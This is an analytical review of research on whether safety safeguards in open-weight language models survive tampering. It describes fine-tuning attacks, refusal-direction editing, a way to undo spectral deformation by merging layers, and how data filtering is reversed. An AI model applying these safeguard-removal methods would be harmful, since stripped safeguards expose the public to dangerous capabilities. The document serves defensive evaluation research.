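The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent. The MMLU figures exclude subjects close to biosecurity, and the accuracy after attack is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks. The last column gives accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, as a share of the same figure for the undefended model.

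| Defence | MMLU before attack | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack | Share of above-chance accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 100 |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 | 80 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 88 |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 80 |
| TAR, less weight on resistance | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 33 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 22 |

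The undefended model scored 45.5 points above chance. After the attacks, the RMU model scored 39.9 points above chance (88% of the undefended model's margin) and the TAR model 10.2 points (22%). Random Mapping alone resisted the attacks only slightly better than RMU, so TAR's advantage comes from training against simulated attacks. However, TAR lowered MMLU accuracy by 12.6 points, which is 30% of the undefended model's margin above chance on that test.

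An average is also a poor measure of security, because an attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result. Suppose that two of the 26 attacks brought accuracy back to 70.5% and the other 24 averaged 32.3%. The overall average would still be 35.2%, but anyone who tried all 26 would recover the model's original accuracy. Two of the actual attacks used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance to this kind of attack varied. Most of the others were variations on ordinary fine-tuning with the same biology dataset, so the average mostly reflects that one approach.

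TAR did much less to preserve refusal. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, the attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training and 84.8% for circuit breakers. The rate for RepNoise was 74.5%, but on the older Llama-2 model. TAR also made the model easier to jailbreak before any tampering. HarmBench's attacks succeeded 31.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% for ordinary refusal training. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

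### Small changes that defeated both defences

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested the RepNoise and TAR models as originally released. They examined the claim that a RepNoise model keeps refusing after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and the claim in the first version of the TAR paper that attackers can't recover biosecurity knowledge within 5,000 steps. They used only fine-tuning attacks, which both defences were built to resist.

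Qi and colleagues' simplest change was to shuffle the attacker's training examples. The RepNoise code had kept them in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times in random orders, and at the two higher learning rates the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as an undefended one. They then repeated three of the attacks on TAR five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, the most successful run of each attack raised it above 60%. The published figures for both defences were genuine, since they fell within the range of the new results, but they came from single runs and so didn't show how much the outcome could vary.

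Replacing the original training code with a widely used public program made the attacks more reliable. Keeping the first weight updates small did the same for the attack on TAR. Qi and colleagues had noticed that the first steps of fine-tuning a TAR model produced extremely large updates, which they suspect damaged the model before it could relearn anything. With smaller early updates, the attack consistently recovered most of the biosecurity accuracy, with almost no extra computation. This suggests that TAR's protection depended largely on making fine-tuning unstable. Consistent with this, Tamirisa and colleagues remarked that when TAR kept biosecurity accuracy low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was low too.

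Qi and colleagues also tested whether the defences had removed harmful knowledge from the models. They reasoned that training on unrelated data shouldn't restore knowledge that is gone. But fine-tuning the TAR model on text whose content it was meant to retain restored much of its accuracy on biosecurity questions. An automatic labeller had separated that text from the hazardous material, so some relevant biology may have remained in it, though probably not enough to explain such a large recovery. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of its tendency to answer harmful questions.

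The RepNoise paper had reported that the defence mitigates this kind of attack, but its own figures support this only weakly. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, training the model to be absolutely obedient raised its score from 1.03 to 3.4 with RepNoise and from 1.02 to 4.2 without it. After training on Alpaca's ordinary instructions, the model with RepNoise was more harmful (2.13) than the model without it (1.68).

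Even some of the starting measurements were misleading. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. They also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test set appeared in the data used for the defence and the attacks.

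TAR's MMLU score understated its side effects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a corrected TAR model scored 4.8%, against 74.4% for the original Llama-3. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 21.1% against 54.7%. MMLU only requires the model to choose one of four options, while these tests require a written answer, and the TAR model often wrote nonsense. It also gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as what microbiology is. Its rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, possibly because TAR training had weakened the effects of its earlier refusal training.

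### Narrower claims, and the authors' reply

Qi and colleagues compare testing a defence to certifying a safe, where one rating means that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A developer can make a similarly limited claim about a model, rather than claim that it resists every attack, by specifying which changes to the weights the defence should resist and testing that range thoroughly. The developer should repeat each attack with different random seeds, report the worst result, and use attack software that others have already tested well. Qi and colleagues also recommend running a broad set of capability and safety tests, and being cautious about the word "unlearning" until tests show that the knowledge doesn't return when the prompt changes or the model is trained on unrelated data.

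Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of the findings in a revised version of their paper. They reported that TAR had been vulnerable to chat formatting because the data it was supposed to retain included hazardous material. The vulnerability disappeared after they cleaned the data and retrained the model. They also found that a software bug had limited the attacks to example orders already used in training the defence. After fixing the bug, they confirmed that results vary at 1,000 steps, but they report that the defence holds consistently for 500 steps against nearly all of their attacks.

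The abstract's claim changed accordingly, from resistance to "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning in the first version to hundreds in the current one. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results don't directly refute the narrower claim. TAR's weakness to LoRA still limits that claim, because the LoRA attacks lasted 500 steps.

The revised paper also shows how much TAR depends on anticipating the attacker. One attack that combined harmless and hazardous training data had broken earlier versions, reaching an average accuracy of 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of it to the simulated attacks lowered this to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that defenders can patch specific weaknesses, though the developer of an open-weight model can patch only future releases.

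### A common test for defences

TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, follows much of this advice. Its nine attacks include fine-tuning on harmless, harmful and multilingual data, an attack on embeddings, and three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains the model to comply when a request contains a particular jailbreak. The researchers tried 40 combinations of training settings for each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the benchmark's limit on lost ability, so the scores are close to the best an attacker could do. However, the benchmark measures refusal, so it doesn't test TAR's stronger claim about dangerous knowledge. It also doesn't include RepNoise.

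Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence. TAR ranked first, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%. Contrastive representation learning (CRL), an extension of circuit breakers, preserved the model's ability and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, but it did no better than no defence against malicious attacks, with a worst-case score of 0.87. ReFAT, circuit breakers and a related method called latent adversarial training brought no clear improvement.

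The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters. TAR was again the only defence to show any resistance without a collapse in ability. It lowered the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

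Some of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a much shorter attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. They tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against this attack. Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, and the version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 0.39 to 0.22. Under full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every model with either defence scored at least 0.82, whether or not the defence had been tuned.

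## Whether safety built into weights can be durable

No existing method makes a safeguard impossible to undo, so the practical debate about durability is whether undoing one takes more resources, such as computing time, suitable training data and skill, than an attacker will commit. The attacker willing to commit the most matters most, because that person can publish the modified model for everyone else to download.

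The case against durability has four premises. Most safeguards only suppress harmful knowledge, which a little training can restore. An attacker can also teach a model harmful knowledge it never learned, though this takes more training. An attacker with enough computing power can always retrain a model, whatever the defence. Finally, a model that lacks some knowledge can look it up.

### Premise 1: suppressed knowledge comes back cheaply

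If a defence leaves harmful knowledge in the weights, an attacker may not need to train the model. Kuo and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on TAR and on SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. SEAM does this by making the weight changes that would improve the model on harmful text oppose those that would improve it on harmless text. This affects only attackers who train the model. Kuo and colleagues instead edited the refusal direction out of the weights. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests, before and after the edit.

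| Test | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |

These figures again use the best of 96 variants of the edit, but the attacker can do most of the searching in advance. Against SEAM, a single variant picked at random succeeded on 4% of AdvBench requests, while one chosen by its results on separate requests succeeded on 84%.

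TAR seems to have held up better, especially on HarmBench and BeaverTails. However, the same paper also reports success rates of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench for the full search against TAR, and an experiment with a different judge model gave 83% on BeaverTails. The TAR model also scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to lost ability.

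A defender can also train against the edit. Kuo and colleagues simulated the edit during training and made the edited model worse at predicting harmful text. On a small Gemma model, this lowered the edit's success rate on BeaverTails from 93% to 49% with no other defence, from 80% to 64% with SEAM, and from 76% to 55% with TAR. With no other defence, the model also refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. The attack becomes less reliable, but one that works half the time still takes little effort, so the premise holds for these defences.

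### Premise 2: missing knowledge costs more to restore, but attackers can restore it

Pretraining data filtering is the strongest reply to the first premise, because it is meant to keep the knowledge out of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

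The researchers used WMDP to test what the models had learned about biology. Because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biosecurity questions, far above chance, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

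O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the subjects filtered out of their training data. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, while earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text gave them none of the missing knowledge, although it quickly disabled circuit breakers. TAR and RepNoise had failed a similar test by Qi and colleagues, so the Wikipedia result is good evidence that filtering prevents a model from learning the material and doesn't just hide what it has learned.

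But 10,000 steps is not expensive for a model of this size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with suitable training text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. It might also take much less training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, brought a *Deep Ignorance* model to 60% on the standard biosecurity questions in about 126 steps. Under the same conditions, TAR lasted about 66 steps and RepNoise about 33. But O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on those questions, so a filtered model that passes 60% this quickly may have partly learned how to take the test.

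The benefit of filtering also depends on what the developer removes and how thoroughly. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering at Anthropic cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a random baseline, without reducing useful abilities. By contrast, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and the model did about as well on biology tests as its other results would predict. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents, and that filtering becomes more effective as models grow.

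Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models in October 2026. These models learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins. The effect on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

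Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored nearly all of the lost performance. At every size this took no more than 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. Computing time for the largest model cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size because larger models had lost more performance to filtering, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They trained only one model of each kind, so the trend is uncertain. Their tests also measure skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

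Their estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which was small here because most protein sequences are public. Restricting access to data that isn't public could make filtering more durable, since the models learned little about a family of viruses without examples from it. Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how, in one weekend, someone with no expertise in biology used a coding agent to retrain Evo 2, an open-weight model of genomes, on data its developers had filtered out.

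Defenders have also tried to make a model hard to teach. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that ordinary unlearning methods don't achieve this. They took a model that had never seen a set of facts about 20 fictional authors, applied an unlearning method using some of those facts, and then fine-tuned the model on others. With RMU, one of these methods, the model's score for reproducing the new facts rose from 0.032 to 0.257. Their method finds the parts of the network that change most during such learning and pushes them into a range where they pass on almost no training signal. In their tests, it resisted fine-tuning better than the unlearning methods did.

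### Premise 3: an attacker with enough computing power can always retrain

No defence helps against an attacker who can afford to train a new model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues exclude that attacker and ask how much a defender can slow down someone who starts from the released weights. They begin with a standard result about training. Under idealized conditions, the best method that uses only the slope of the loss is certain to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss after about

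$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2Ld^2}{\varepsilon}}$$

steps. Here $d$ is the distance from the starting weights to the attacker's target, and $L$ is a limit on the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope can change. High curvature forces training to take small steps, because large ones overshoot. A defender who raises $L$ by a factor of 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps in this guarantee by 100.

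Spectral deformation (SpecDef) raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. It greatly enlarges a few of a layer's singular values, the factors by which the layer stretches its input, and adds another layer that cancels the change. For example, a model that computes $y = 3x$ could instead multiply $x$ by 30,000 and then by 0.0001. The result is the same, but adding 0.0001 to the second weight now doubles the output. To avoid such jumps, training must take steps so small that they barely change the rest of the model.

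Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned biosecurity knowledge through another method. With singular values multiplied by 10,000, every attempt to retrain the knowledge with AdamW, a standard training algorithm, broke the model within about 20 steps. Some attempts with another algorithm, Muon, lasted much longer at that setting, but these also failed quickly with a multiplier of 100,000. Scores on general tests changed by about one point at most, even with a multiplier of a billion. But SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker can also easily reverse it by merging each added layer with the one it cancels. In the example above, this means multiplying 30,000 by 0.0001 to get back to 3.

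The proof concerns defences that hide the change better. It assumes that the model's inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between its weight matrices can't amplify signals, or their rates of change, without limit. Under these assumptions, a defender who wants to raise the curvature as far as necessary without changing the model's output has to enlarge the singular values of the weight matrices. An attacker can then spread each enlarged value over several layers. If the largest is $M$ and the network has $n$ layers, replacing each layer with up to $k$ layers adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers and reduces the largest value to $M^{1/k}$. For $M$ equal to one million, replacing each layer with two reduces the largest value to 1,000, and replacing each with three reduces it to 100.

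The resources an attacker needs therefore grow much more slowly than the defender's multiplier. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 made the model about four times larger, and undoing one of 10 million made it about ten times larger. The larger model needed 9.3 gigabytes of memory, which many consumer graphics cards have. The same growth would be expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but a government could easily afford it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that this kind of defence is useful against accidental loss of safeguards and attackers with few resources, but can't secure a model against determined attackers.

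The proof doesn't rule out every safeguard in weights. Filtering, for instance, doesn't depend on curvature. It may work by increasing $d$ in the formula, since the weights of a model that never learned a subject are further from what the subject requires. Rosati and colleagues see little promise in increasing $d$, because pretrained weights are usually already close to what a new task needs, but filtering changes the pretraining itself. For stronger guarantees, Rosati and colleagues suggest methods such as encryption and hardware that checks what software is running, which would restrict how people can use the weights.

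### Premise 4: a model can look up what it doesn't know

A user can give a filtered model the missing information without retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using the abstract, so filtering and circuit breakers complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

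O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can give a model the right document could also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is most convincing when the answer is in one short passage, as it was in their test. The test doesn't show whether a filtered model could find the right sources itself, combine several of them, or help a novice apply them, which are the tasks where a capable model would most likely help. OpenAI has found that web browsing substantially improves its models' results on biological risk tests, but the subject had not been removed from those models' training data. How much a large filtered model could do with a search tool remains untested.

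### What developers can do in the meantime

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, consider tamper resistance a tractable problem. Qi and colleagues urge caution because defences have often failed under small changes to an attack. The two positions are compatible if "tractable" means defenders can keep making attacks harder, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether attacks are hard enough now.

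Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would defeat the model's safeguards and measured what they would gain, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes. The imagined attacker had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers removed the model's refusals and used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, giving it a web browser for the biology tasks.

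The resulting model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests. On that one, it was a point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. The modified model was slightly more capable in biology than the best open-weight models of the time, but the researchers hadn't fine-tuned those models in the same way, so the real difference was probably smaller. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

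This approach doesn't require the safeguard to last, but it can justify a release only while the model would be acceptably safe without the safeguard. Another weakness of comparing each new model with those already available is that small increases in risk could add up to a large one.

### Whether removable safety means unchanged goals

Five weight updates can undo refusal training. The evidence suggests that the training only hid harmful knowledge, since editing out the refusal direction was enough to bring harmful answers back. These experiments can't show whether the training also left the model's goals unchanged, in the sense of something that guides its choices across many situations, because they measured only whether models answered requests and test questions.

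One would also expect safeguards to be easy to remove if safety training had changed a model's goals and fine-tuning had then changed them again. Refusal training is itself brief compared with pretraining, so if brief training could only reveal goals the model already had, the success of refusal training would show that the model had been inclined to refuse all along.

Removing the refusal direction is also ambiguous because it may keep the model from recognizing a request as harmful. Kuo and colleagues examined this in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. After the edit, the representations of the harmful requests that the model answered had moved towards those of the harmless ones. The model still refused every harmful request whose representation had stayed distinct. This looks more like a failure to recognize harm than indifference to it. However,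 the model also refused several requests whose representations had moved, so recognition can't be the whole explanation.

The results on filtering also don't carry over from knowledge to goals. Casper and colleagues find that filtering out whole fields of science can give lasting protection, while filtering aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusal, does not. To learn whether safety training changes goals, researchers would have to observe what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, for example when a harmful shortcut would help it finish an ordinary task. They could then check whether the tampering that restores harmful answers also changes those choices.
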